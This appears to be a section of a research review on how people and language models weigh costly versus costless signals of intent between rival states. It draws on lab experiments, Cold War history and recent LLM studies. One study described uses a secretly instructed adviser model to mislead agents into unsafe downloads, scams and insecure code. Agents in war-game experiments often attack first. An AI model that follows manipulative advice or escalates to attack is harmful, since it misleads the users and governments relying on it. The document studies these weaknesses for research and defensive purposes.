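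Participants first played this game five times without messages. They then played a version in which the defender had to tell each challenger what they would do if challenged, either "I will fight" or "I will not fight." Only the current challenger saw the message, so a bluffer had no reputation to lose. Theory predicts that the message will change nothing, because every defender has the same reason to threaten.

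Defenders threatened in 91 percent of cases. Even if every strong defender made a threat, nearly 87 percent of the weak ones must have done so too, so a threat should have raised the probability that a defender was strong only from 33 to about 37 percent. Yet the share of first challengers who attacked fell from 83 percent in the silent game to 38 percent after a threat.

Challengers had reason to heed the threat, because weak defenders became more likely to fight after saying they would. The same defenders fought first challengers 16 percentage points more often, on average, than they had in the silent game. Tingley and Walter suggest that a threat showed that the defender understood the game, in which even a weak defender benefits from fighting early to scare off later challengers. Some people may also dislike going back on their word, even when nobody else will find out.

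Threats had the strongest effect when challengers had no other information about the defender. Second challengers who faced a defender that nobody had yet tested attacked every time in the silent game and 52 percent of the time after a threat. If the defender had already fought someone, the rates were 26 and 12 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. In later rounds, threats no longer deterred challengers who had not seen the defender back down, and challengers relied on the defender's record instead. The main comparisons rest on only 16 people, all of whom played the silent game first, although Tingley and Walter found little sign that learning explained the change.

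Peaceful words may not work as well as threats. A state that believes a false reassurance may leave itself open to attack, whereas a challenger who believes a bluff misses a gain, so the state should demand more evidence before acting. Experiments also support Yoder's argument that promises of restraint bind leaders less than threats do. In some, people punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for not carrying out threats, and in others they did not punish them for breaking assurances at all.

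Threats usually contain a reassurance. As Yoder recounts, the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the listener also believes "and if you do I won't". But a defender in the laboratory game could not attack a challenger who stayed out, so the experiment did not test this reassurance.

Experiments in which the players' interests overlap more provide some evidence that peaceful words have an effect. Tingley and Walter describe one by Stephen Majeski and Shane Fricks in which people playing a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, cooperated more when they could talk first. In another experiment, on bargaining, liars did better in the short run but their partners later punished them. People don't treat costless statements as worthless, even where simple models imply they should. None of these experiments compared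 a costless reassurance with a costly one from the same sender, so they don't show how much more persuasive the costly one would have been.

### How much a higher price persuades

People do not always take costly signals into account. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports three experiments in which senders could pay a sunk cost to back up a threat. Senders randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to pay, as theory predicts, but receivers were no more likely to give way when the sender had paid. The cost was 2 on a scale of 10, enough in theory to separate resolved senders from bluffers completely. Costless threats deterred 51 percent of receivers in the online experiment and 56 percent in one at MIT.

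Quek's later study of the four kinds of cost helps to explain this result. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about an imaginary Country X that threatens war unless Country Z leaves a disputed territory. Each person saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

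| Kind of cost | Free threat | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds of cost, a low cost was no more convincing than none. Fearon had suggested that this could happen because a half-hearted signal shows that the sender was unwilling to pay for a stronger one. Reducible costs were the exception, perhaps because a sender that recovers its money by acting has an obvious motive to act. Installment costs had the least effect, and even high ones did not reliably make a threat more credible than a free one, which suggests that people discount future payments. If so, the expense of hosting inspectors would reassure less than the information they supply.

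The threats in the first column all cost nothing and differ only in how the sentence describes the missing cost, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That spread of 1.34 points is larger than the effect of going from a no-cost to a high-cost threat in every experiment except the one on reducible costs. Wording alone can therefore shift people's judgments as much as a large change in cost, at least when the scenario gives them little else to consider.

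These participants were individual members of the public, but governments decide in groups. A large experiment summarized on the research page of Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, compared groups with individuals. Groups initially rated an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did, and they revised their estimates less when new information arrived. If groups judge hostility in the same way, a committee that begins suspicious will be harder to reassure than its members would be on their own. However, the experiment measured judgments of resolve, and a resolute adversary may still be benign.

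### Who sees the cost

Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, argue that how costly a signal is depends on the observer as well as the sender, although in theory it depends only on the sender. They ran two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted inspections and limits on its nuclear program. The people who changed their minds most in response to costly signals were those who needed reassurance least, so the signals divided opinion further.

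People with different priors can apply the same likelihood ratio and still change their opinions by different amounts, so unequal changes are not in themselves irrational. But Kertzer and colleagues argue that people embrace information that suits their wider beliefs and look for faults in information that doesn't, which amounts to using different likelihood ratios.

Even different ratios don't necessarily reflect motivated skepticism. Someone who already believes that Iran has secret nuclear sites will think that a hostile Iran would lose very little by allowing inspections of the declared ones. That person can reason correctly and still see almost no signal in the inspections, because the disagreement is over the facts that determine how much Iran would lose. To tell this apart from motivated skepticism, a study would have to ask people what they think a hostile state would lose by the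 act, as well as how far the act changed their minds.

Experience in government does not seem to remove the effect of outlook. Quek mentions a 2018 study by Keren Yarhi-Milo and two colleagues in which current and former members of Israel's parliament responded to costly signals much as the public did. Both tied hands and sunk costs made an adversary's threat more credible to them. How credible a member found the threat depended on the member's views on foreign policy, not on military or political experience.

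### What leaders and intelligence services looked at

Archives show which evidence officials used when they had far more of it than any participant in an experiment. *Knowing the Adversary* (Yarhi-Milo, 2014) examines how Britain assessed Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and second-term Reagan administrations assessed the Soviet Union. Intelligence services inferred intentions mainly from military capabilities, which they had the staff and expertise to count. Leaders gave more weight to vivid evidence, especially their own impressions of the other side's leader, and to evidence that fitted their existing theories.

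Chamberlain, for example, wrote to his sister after meeting Hitler in September 1938 that he had seen "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". A liar could have said everything Hitler said in that meeting as easily as an honest man. When Chamberlain spoke with Mussolini four months later, he was judging Germany by its military forces, as an intelligence officer would have.

In the late 1970s, officials in Washington read the same reports and reached different conclusions. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, saw Soviet intervention in the Horn of Africa as part of a pattern of expansion, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, saw opportunism in a local conflict. Carter changed his mind abruptly after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and said the invasion had altered his view of Soviet goals more than anything else during his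 time in office. The episode fits signaling theory, because an invasion is costly and informative, but it also fits Yarhi-Milo's account, because an invasion is vivid.

Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min (2019), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, used more than 18,000 declassified documents to statistically relate Soviet statements and actions during the Berlin crisis of 1958–63 to the White House's estimates of Soviet resolve. Material actions moved those estimates more than either public or private statements did. Private statements had more influence than public ones, the reverse of what one would expect if public commitment is what makes a statement costly. Their explanation is that public statements are noisy, because governments make so many of them for so many audiences, while private messages are more precise.

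Soviet leaders also responded to acts that seemed to require little sacrifice. During the Berlin crisis, Kennedy expanded the armed forces and planned fallout shelters, steps that Jervis thought would have made little difference in a war. Quek notes that they still went further than Khrushchev had expected. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the naval blockade did not immediately persuade Khrushchev to back down. Shortly before he proposed a settlement on October 26, he received reports that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties, that US forces had gone on high alert and that an invasion was close. The hospital order had an advantage over a speech because it looked like preparation and was not addressed to him.

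The same crisis included a private reassurance, Kennedy's promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Tingley and Walter report the common view that this promise helped persuade Khrushchev to withdraw his missiles from Cuba. They also note that the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali argue instead that Khrushchev had already decided to retreat when he learned that Kennedy had accepted the trade. If Fursenko and Naftali are right, the best-known success of a private promise is weak evidence that such promises work. The withdrawal alone can't show which view is right, because Khrushchev would have withdrawn the missiles either way.

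### Gorbachev's troop cuts of 1988

On December 7, 1988, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations General Assembly that his country would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years, without asking for anything in return. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband. Units trained for assault landings and river crossings would also leave, and Soviet forces across Europe would cut 10,000 tanks.

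The cuts were close to the act that Kydd's theory calls for, since tank divisions and river-crossing units in central Europe were most useful to an army planning to move west. Kydd's 2005 book treats the cuts as part of a series of costly signals that built Western trust. When Yoder and Haynes wrote, Kydd's case study was the only other empirical test of the theory they knew of.

There were also reasonable grounds for doubt. Military spending was straining the Soviet economy, so even a hostile government might have wanted a few years to recover. By NATO's count, the Warsaw Pact had about three times as many tanks in Europe as NATO did, and would still have about two and a half times as many after the cuts. Both points lower the likelihood ratio, but it stays above 1.

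Some Western leaders had changed their minds before Gorbachev announced the cuts. In Moscow in May 1988, a reporter asked Ronald Reagan whether he still considered the Soviet Union an evil empire, and he said he had been talking about "another time, another era". Margaret Thatcher said in November that the Cold War was over. Both had met Gorbachev several times, which supports Yarhi-Milo's emphasis on personal impressions. But by May the Soviet Union had also begun to leave Afghanistan and had signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles and admitted American inspectors. The leaders formed their impressions over the same period as these costly acts, so the record doesn't cleanly separate their effects.

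The announcement surprised the CIA. Douglas MacEachin, who ran its Soviet analysis, told a Senate committee that month that people would have called his analysts crazy if they had predicted a unilateral cut of that size. The surprise shows that the analysts' picture of Soviet policy was missing something, but it does not by itself show that the sender was benign, since the cut might have been equally unlikely from a benign or a hostile sender.

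The new administration of George H. W. Bush was slow to draw conclusions. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, said the Cold War was not over and suggested Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble within the Western alliance. Bush ordered a policy review that lasted months. In an April intelligence estimate, some American analysts thought the Soviet changes were largely tactical, meant to gain a breathing space, while others saw a fundamental rethinking of Soviet interests. In May, Bush called for further Soviet action, including deeper force cuts and self-determination for Eastern Europe.

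The estimates changed as the Soviet Union took those actions. By September, with withdrawals under way, American intelligence had concluded that NATO would have considerably more warning of an attack. This judgment was about Soviet military capability, so analysts could make it without deciding what Gorbachev wanted. That autumn, the Soviet Union let communist governments across Eastern Europe fall without sending in troops. A state intent on dominating Europe would have lost far more by this than by disbanding six divisions, and it could not easily have reversed the loss. When Bush met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, he offered economic cooperation and support for Soviet reform.

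Bush's advisers, like the more pessimistic players at Purdue, responded to costly acts, but they started out suspicious and needed a lot of convincing. Reagan and Thatcher needed less convincing. The human standard is therefore a range that depends on the receiver's outlook, and much of it falls below the response that signaling theory recommends. A language model that updated on a rival's disarmament exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes would respond more to reassurance than many of the people it was advising.

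## Whether language models discount what interested parties say

A government benefits if its rivals believe its missiles are defensive, so its claim that they are should get less weight than the same claim from someone with nothing to gain. Adjusting trust in a statement to the speaker's intentions and incentives is a skill psychologists call motivational vigilance. Vigilance about competence, or judging whether the speaker knows the answer, is a separate skill. A defense ministry usually knows what its missiles are for, so its rivals mainly need to judge its motives.

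*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on motivational vigilance in language models, the last of which used real advertisements.

### Spied answers and offered advice

The first experiment adapts a game that Watson and Morgan ran with people. Two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate how many more are blue than yellow. After Player 1 answers, Player 2 gets harder pictures with the same answers, makes a guess, sees one number from Player 1 and may revise the guess. The number is either advice that Player 1 chose to give or Player 1's actual answer, which Player 2 has "spied". In the cooperative version, both players earn a dollar whenever either is right. In the competitive version, only the player with more right answers earns anything.

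GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both roles against themselves. As Player 2, both models moved their guesses further toward spied answers than toward advice, and further when the players shared rewards than when they competed. People had moved only slightly further toward spied answers (37 percent of the way) than toward advice (34 percent). Asking the models to reason step by step made them move further toward both, and more than 60 percent of the way in three of four cases. Some of this deference was sensible, because the models' own first guesses were right less than half the time and Player 1 had seen an easier picture.

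The instructions stated that advice did not have to be honest and that spying always revealed the other player's real guess. The experiment therefore shows that models can apply a warning about motives, which is easier than noticing a motive without being warned.

Jervis drew a similar distinction in his 1970 book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations*. According to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, he separated signals, which an actor can send "on the cheap", from indices, which are too costly or too integral to the actor to fake. Advice in the circle game is a signal. A spied answer works like an index, because Player 1 gave it to earn points and did not know anyone would look. Khrushchev had a similar reason to take seriously the 1962 order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. But governments know that rivals watch them with satellites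 and spies, so they can stage some of what those rivals find.

The game has no counterpart to Gorbachev's troop cuts, because Player 1 cannot send a deliberate message that would seriously disadvantage a liar.

### Friends, strangers and commissions

In the second experiment, a model reads that someone has recommended a product, such as a credit card. The speaker is a romantic partner, a close friend, a neighbor or a stranger, and earns a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 for the referral. The model rates how good the offer probably is for each of the 16 combinations of speaker and bonus. In separate conversations, it rates how much each speaker cares about the listener and how attractive each bonus is. Wu and colleagues used three settings, from finance, real estate and medicine.

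They compared the ratings with a rational model of vigilance by Oktar and colleagues. It assumes that speakers weigh the listener's interests against their own:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

Here λ (lambda) is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (cares only about themselves) to 1 (cares only about the listener). Speakers tend to choose the words that would bring the highest joint reward if the listener took them at face value. A vigilant listener reasons backward from the words by considering how likely this speaker would have been to recommend a bad product.

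Suppose a bad card would cost the listener $100 and the speaker would earn $1,000 by recommending it. For a stranger with a λ of 0.1, the joint reward from recommending it is −10 + 900 = 890, so the stranger recommends the card. For a partner with a λ of 0.95, it is −95 + 50 = −45, so the partner keeps quiet. The stranger would recommend the card whether it was good or bad, so the stranger's recommendation has a likelihood ratio close to 1, while the partner's is good evidence that the card isn't bad. Without the bonus, even the stranger has a slight reason not to recommend a bad card.

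The table gives the average correlation of each language model's ratings with the rational model's and with people's. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly in step.

| Model | Kind | With the rational model | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Large, non-reasoning | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Large, non-reasoning | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Large, non-reasoning | 0.85 | 0.94 |
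| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Large, non-reasoning | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Small | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Small | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3-4B | Small | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did worse than the large non-reasoning ones. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the rational model was 0.79 when it received the recommendation directly and −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it, which is the position of a model advising a minister. But all ten models came out in 2024 or early 2025, and newer reasoning models may not have this weakness.

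A high correlation doesn't show that a language model discounts advice by the right amount. A language model that consistently lowered its ratings by only a tenth as much as the rational model requires would still correlate perfectly with it. The rational model also took its inputs from each language model's own ratings of trust and incentives, so a language model that trusted strangers far too much could still have a high correlation. Each conversation also covered all 16 combinations, which made the differences between speakers easy to notice.

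### Real advertisements

In the third experiment, Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos and removed the brand names. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B rated the product's quality, how much the deal benefited the channel, and the channel's trustworthiness. Correlations with the rational model fell to between −0.01 and 0.19.

Wu and colleagues then added a sentence asking the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives in recommending the product. The correlation rose in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, significantly in eight, but never exceeded 0.31. Correlations were also higher for shorter transcripts. In one version of the test with the added sentence, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.39 for the shortest quarter of transcripts and about zero for the longest.

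Wu and colleagues conclude that other details partly distract the language models from the speaker's motives. The low correlations may also have other causes. Every channel was paid to advertise, so incentives probably varied less than in the second experiment, and a narrow range lowers correlations. The transcripts also contained product information that the rational model leaves out. Still, a crisis briefing is more like a long transcript than a two-line story about a neighbor and a credit card, so the third experiment is probably the better guide to how language models would read a briefing.

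### Recognizing bad advice and following it

Newer models are also easy to mislead. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. The models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best deal from listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 acted as an adviser that had the right answer and secret instructions either to help or to mislead. The tested models were told only that the suggestions came from an external adviser.

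The agents solved about 71 percent of the tasks without advice, 91 percent with helpful advice and 31 percent with misleading advice. Yet when Robinson and colleagues asked the agents to rate the recommended action from −1 (harmful to the goal) to 1 (ideal), misleading recommendations averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. The agents could distinguish good advice from bad but often didn't use that ability when choosing what to do. The study used only 24 tasks, but misleading advice lowered the average score of every model.

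A warning that the advice might be manipulative raised performance with misleading advisers by 18 points. A "vigilance harness" raised it by 36 points, almost to the level reached without advice. The harness splits the decision into three separate queries. The first extracts the action that the adviser recommends, the second rates that action without seeing the adviser's argument, and the third picks an action without any advice. A program uses the rating to update its estimate of how useful the adviser is, then follows the adviser only if that estimate exceeds the agent's estimated ability to solve the task alone.

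With honest advisers, however, the warning lowered performance by 16 points and the harness lowered it by 17. The harness did so partly because its formula starts each adviser at a score of 0.5, and even a perfect rating for the first suggestion raises this only to 0.75. An agent whose own ability is 0.7 will therefore reject a first suggestion that differs from its own choice unless it rates the suggestion above about 0.89. This means the harness protects agents partly by making them ignore advice, including advice they should have taken.

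### Track records, repetition and confident claims

Models can also identify the more reliable source and still fail to act on the difference. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) present models with two sources that disagree about a fact. One has been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight, which is no better than chance. The researchers then swap the two records and change nothing else. If past accuracy is the only guide, the odds are 7 to 1 in favor of the better source, so a model should always switch to the source that now has the better record.

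GPT-6 Sol did so every time. The exchange changed Kimi-K2.6's choices by 88 percentage points, Grok 4.3's by 73, Claude Opus 4.7's by 33, GPT-5.4's by 6 and Qwen3.8-27B's by zero. When asked, all six identified the better record at least 98 percent of the time. Restating the facts and adding a rule for weighing them raised the effect from 1 point to 64 in another Qwen model, but hardly affected a smaller one. When the researchers supplied a trusted record that settled the question, most models almost always answered correctly. A confirmed inspection report might therefore persuade many models that a withdrawal had happened, provided the prompt presents the inspectors as reliable.

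Repeating a claim should add little to it, but repetition can sway models. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 older models conflicting facts about invented people, places and organizations. The models generally favored government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But showing the same social media user's information twice reversed the preference for the government. When two users shared a single copy of the information, the preference barely changed, so repeating the text had more influence than increasing the number of people sharing it. Zhang and colleagues found that the effect of repetition varies among newer models. Repeating a report shifted Claude Opus 4.7's choices by 17 points, GPT-5.4's by only 3, and GPT-6 Sol's by 23 in the opposite direction.

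The preference for governments could make models too willing to accept official statements about weapons. Trusting a civil registry on someone's date of birth is reasonable, but a defense ministry has an interest in how others see its missiles. Schuster and colleagues did not test governments speaking in their own interest, so the preference may not extend to such statements.

A claim can also gain influence by sounding rigorous. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, had six models make an estimate from a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed. In one scenario, an analyst gave an estimate of customer retention with a margin of error far too narrow for a sample of 2,400. When the models reviewed this claim on its own, they spotted the flaw at least 95 percent of the time. In the discussion, they usually missed it or endorsed the analyst anyway. Across three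 scenarios, adding impossible statistics to a sound method raised the analyst's influence about 74 percent as much as adding valid statistics did.

Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist naming the exact errors to look for. Three models became less trusting of the impossible statistics, but also of the valid ones, which Pradhan and Goley call blanket skepticism. That description is a little harsh, because GPT-5.4's reliance on the analyst fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones, on a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the analyst). The other three models did not become meaningfully more skeptical of the impossible statistics.

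### How far evidence moves the models

Few studies compare the size of a model's update with the one Bayes' rule requires. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, using small reasoning models that answered multiple-choice questions. They added a hint that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a certain answer was right, and repeated each question hundreds of times to measure how the hint changed the odds of choosing that answer. In the two models they studied most closely, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, the dog's opinion multiplied the odds by seven or more on average. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still multiplied them by about 1.5.

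Guo and colleagues also told these two models how often a source was right. With four possible answers, a source that is right 25 percent of the time is only guessing, and a hint from one that is right 5 percent of the time is evidence against the suggested answer. Both models still moved toward the answers these sources suggested. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of the suggested answer should be about 360 times higher after a hint from a source that is right 95 percent of the time than after one from a source that is right 5 percent of the time. The actual ratio was about 4 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma. Testing large models this way would have been too expensive, but GPT-6 Sol's consistent use of track records suggests that some large models would do better.

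The problem extends beyond hints. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs within a conversation, although those with suitable tools could already handle complex updates. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models read 16 pieces of evidence about scientific claims. On average, the evidence multiplied the odds Qwen3 assigned to the true answer by about 2.7, compared with about 1.4 for Claude Opus 5. The smaller change isn't necessarily a mistake, since a model may already have taken some of the evidence into account. But two models that are equally suspicious of a rival at first could draw different conclusions from the same record of disarmament.

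### From advertisers to rival states

The gap between recognizing that a statement is self-serving and acting on that recognition is likely to matter for threat judgments too. A model may correctly call a declaration self-serving when asked, yet still let the declaration influence its advice. A test that only measures how credible the model rates the declaration would miss this.

The reasoning about motives is harder to transfer to rival states. A buyer knows an advertiser's motive and uses it to judge the product, but someone reading a rival state's declaration has to infer the motive. In Oktar's formula, the buyer knows roughly what λ is, while a government that declares peaceful intentions is making a claim about its own λ. Benign and hostile governments both want others to believe this claim, so a government's wish to be believed is no reason to raise the estimate of its hostility. A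 model that has learned to be wary of salespeople might raise it anyway.

Robinson and colleagues' experiment is closer to the problem states face, because the agents didn't know what the adviser wanted. The harness's agents judge advisers by the actions they recommend, much as the intelligence services in Yarhi-Milo's study judged rivals mainly by their forces. But these agents can compare a recommended action with a goal they already know, which is harder for a state judging a missile unit on Yonaguni.

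Too much suspicion is also more dangerous between states than in a market, because a government that ignores honest reassurance may start an arms race, while a buyer who ignores an honest advertisement only misses a bargain. Warnings made models less responsive to honest advisers in one study and to valid statistics in another, so an agent warned about a rival's motives might discount real disarmament as well as peaceful words. None of these experiments varied what a liar would lose by sending a message. A researcher could vary this by placing the same warning before a declaration of peaceful intent and before a report that the rival has disbanded its tank units, then checking whether the warning reduces the influence of both equally.

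## Promises of restraint in simple games between language models

When two language models play against each other, each is both speaker and listener, and an observer can compare a promise of restraint with what the speaker does next. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran games of this kind with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. When the agents could send public messages, the share of games that ended in war fell from 65 percent to 42.5 percent. Nearly all the wars began before any agent had read a promise, so the drop does not show that the models believed each other's promises.

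### A repeated security dilemma

In each period, two agents choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. Chupilkin gave the agents a ranking of the outcomes instead of numerical payoffs. From best to worst, the outcomes are attacking a rival that does nothing, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the rival attacks. Within a single period, attacking therefore gives an agent a better outcome whatever the rival does. Restraint makes sense only for the sake of later periods, and the agents did not know how many there would be. The program ended any game that was still peaceful after ten periods.

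Chupilkin then changed this baseline by adding a third agent, telling the two agents that there would be exactly ten periods, or giving them a public log of messages. Each model played the baseline and each variation 20 times, for 320 games in all. The table shows the percentage that ended in war. Several single-model figures are calculated from totals that Chupilkin reports with one model left out.

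| Model | Baseline | Public messages | Three agents | Known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini | 90 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 30 | 95 | 100 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| All four | 65 | 42.5 | 81.3 | 100 |

The fall in the pooled rate comes almost entirely from Gemini and GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5 usually attacked with or without messages, and Sonnet had no wars without messages, so its rate could not fall.

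The models also sent different kinds of messages. GPT-5 sometimes proposed rules, such as announcing "ATTACK NEXT ROUND" one period ahead so that neither side had to fear a surprise. These proposals made up 29 percent of its messages, while 49 percent argued openly for attacking. Longer games contribute more to these shares, because a peaceful ten-period game produces 20 messages and an immediate war only two. About half of GPT-5's messages must therefore have come from its two peaceful games. GPT-5 Mini kept repeating a stock message that it would do nothing this period and asked the other agent to do the same. Sonnet wrote about partnership and trust in 37 percent of its messages, and Gemini wrote about shared long-term gains in 36 percent.

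### Peace before the first promise

Each agent gave its action and its message in the same reply, and its rival saw the message only in later periods, so agents chose their first action without having read anything from each other. Almost all wars began in the first period, 51 of 52 in the baseline and 33 of 34 with messages. The net reduction of 18 wars therefore came entirely from the first period, before any agent could have believed a rival's promise.

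Games that reached the second period almost always stayed peaceful to the end, whether or not agents could read each other's messages. This happened in 28 of 29 baseline games and in 46 of 47 games with readable messages. Reading promises may have helped keep those 46 games peaceful, but the baseline games show that there were few wars to prevent after the first period even without it.

The fall of 22.5 percentage points is almost four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The description of the game must have changed the agents' opening moves. The baseline prompt, which Chupilkin prints in an annex, asks for an action, a message and the agent's reasoning. Agents in the silent games therefore wrote messages too, so having to write one can't by itself explain the difference. The communication treatment differed in telling agents that the rival would see their message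 and that they would see the rival's.

That knowledge could give an agent a sensible reason to hold back, because if it expects talking to keep later periods peaceful, it has more to lose by ending the game at once. The new wording could also have simply made the situation look like a negotiation. Or an agent may have been reluctant to attack while publishing a friendly statement. This last explanation fits the prompt slightly less well, because the prompt lists the action before the message. A model that filled in the fields in order would have picked its action first, although some models reason privately before they write anything.

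Agents respond to the description of a game before anything has happened in it. Every game had the same ten-period limit, but when the agents were told about the limit, war broke out in all 80 games, 60 of them in the first period. Sonnet went from no wars when it wasn't told to wars in all 20 games when it was. The agents often worked backward from the last period, when there is no future peace left to protect, and concluded that they should attack immediately.

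Chupilkin attributes the effect of messages to signaling and reciprocity, citing the agents' private reasoning. Passages about trust or signaling made up 14 percent of that reasoning in games with messages and 5 percent in games without. In one second-period entry, GPT-5 Mini justified restraint by noting that its rival had signaled cooperation and that it had cooperated itself. But most of these passages come from peaceful games, which last longer and so produce more of them, and most were written after the choice that usually settled the game.

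Wars were also more one-sided with messages. One agent attacked alone in 27 of the 34 wars with messages, compared with 25 of the 52 baseline wars. Chupilkin takes this as a sign that messages are especially good at preventing mutual first strikes, but part of the shift is expected because two attacks coincide less often when each agent attacks less often. These attacks, too, came almost entirely in the first period.

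A simple control would be to give the agents the communication prompt and let them write messages, but keep the log empty. If war still fell by as much, the effect would come from expecting to talk or from the prompt's wording, not from rivals' promises.

### Goodwill, nonsense and numbers

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) avoided the timing problem by showing both agents each other's message before either acted. They used four open models, all much smaller than GPT-5: Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Pairs of agents played four ten-round games without knowing how long the games would last. The table shows how often the agents chose the cooperative action.

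| Game | What the payoffs reward | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defecting, whatever the partner does | 58.6% | 82.1% |
| Snowdrift | Doing the opposite of the partner | 61.6% | 84.4% |
| Stag Hunt | Doing the same as the partner, ideally cooperating | 70.6% | 89.1% |
| Harmony | Cooperating, whatever the partner does | 70.5% | 89.9% |

Receivers changed their actions, but the last row makes it doubtful that trust was the main reason. In Harmony, an agent earns more by cooperating even if its partner defects, so it doesn't need a promise. Messages still raised cooperation by 19 points there, nearly as much as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They seem to have corrected poor play as well as, or instead of, easing fear of defection.

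In games without messages, 92 percent of Qwen's agents and 83 percent of Granite's changed their action after every round, often in step with their partners. Messages largely ended this alternation. Across all models and games, agents switched actions between rounds 64 percent of the time without messages and 19 percent with them. Lorè and colleagues set out to measure this steadiness. A model that stops alternating and settles on cooperation will look more trusting in the averages, regardless of how it judges its partner.

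The messages were also vaguer than promises usually are. The prompt limited each message to one short sentence and forbade agents to disclose their planned actions, so an agent could express goodwill but was not supposed to write "I will choose A." The prompt also warned that messages were not binding and told agents to evaluate them critically.

To find out whether content mattered, Lorè and colleagues replayed decisions from finished games and changed only the latest message. One replacement read "The sky is blue. Grass is green. Seven is odd. Squares have four sides." They calculated how likely the model was to switch action from one round to the next. Compared with no message, the partner's real message made Qwen 13 percentage points less likely to switch, while the irrelevant one made it 8 points more likely. All four models were less likely to switch after the real message than after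 the irrelevant one, by between 5 and 21 points, so the content of the message did affect their choices.

For Granite and Gemma, however, the real message did no better than silence. Granite's play had become far steadier over whole games with messages, so that effect must depend on something other than the latest message, perhaps earlier messages or Granite's own. Qwen responded about equally well when the researchers labeled one of its own messages as its partner's.

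A second test paired the partner's message with its previous move, which is closer to the problem a state faces when judging a rival. The partner had just cooperated (A) or defected (B), and now said either that it would pursue the mutually beneficial outcome or that it would put its own score first. After cooperation, the selfish sentence made Gemma 12 points more likely to switch than the friendly one did, but after defection the friendly sentence made switching more likely, by 24 points. Granite showed the same reversal and Qwen a much weaker version, while the sentence affected Falcon's switching almost only after cooperation.

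How the models interpreted a friendly message therefore depended on what the partner had just done. But the result measures how settled the models' choices were, not which choice they favored. A friendly message from a partner that has just defected could make a model's choice less settled by tempting it to trust the partner or by making it more wary.

Lorè and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Qwen and Falcon during the Prisoner's Dilemma. They found the direction that separated friendly from selfish messages and removed it each time the model chose an action. At one late layer of Qwen, this raised switching from 6 percent to 70 percent. The models' steadiness evidently depends on something related to message content. However, the researchers did not compare this with removing a random direction, so some of the increase may have nothing to do with messages.

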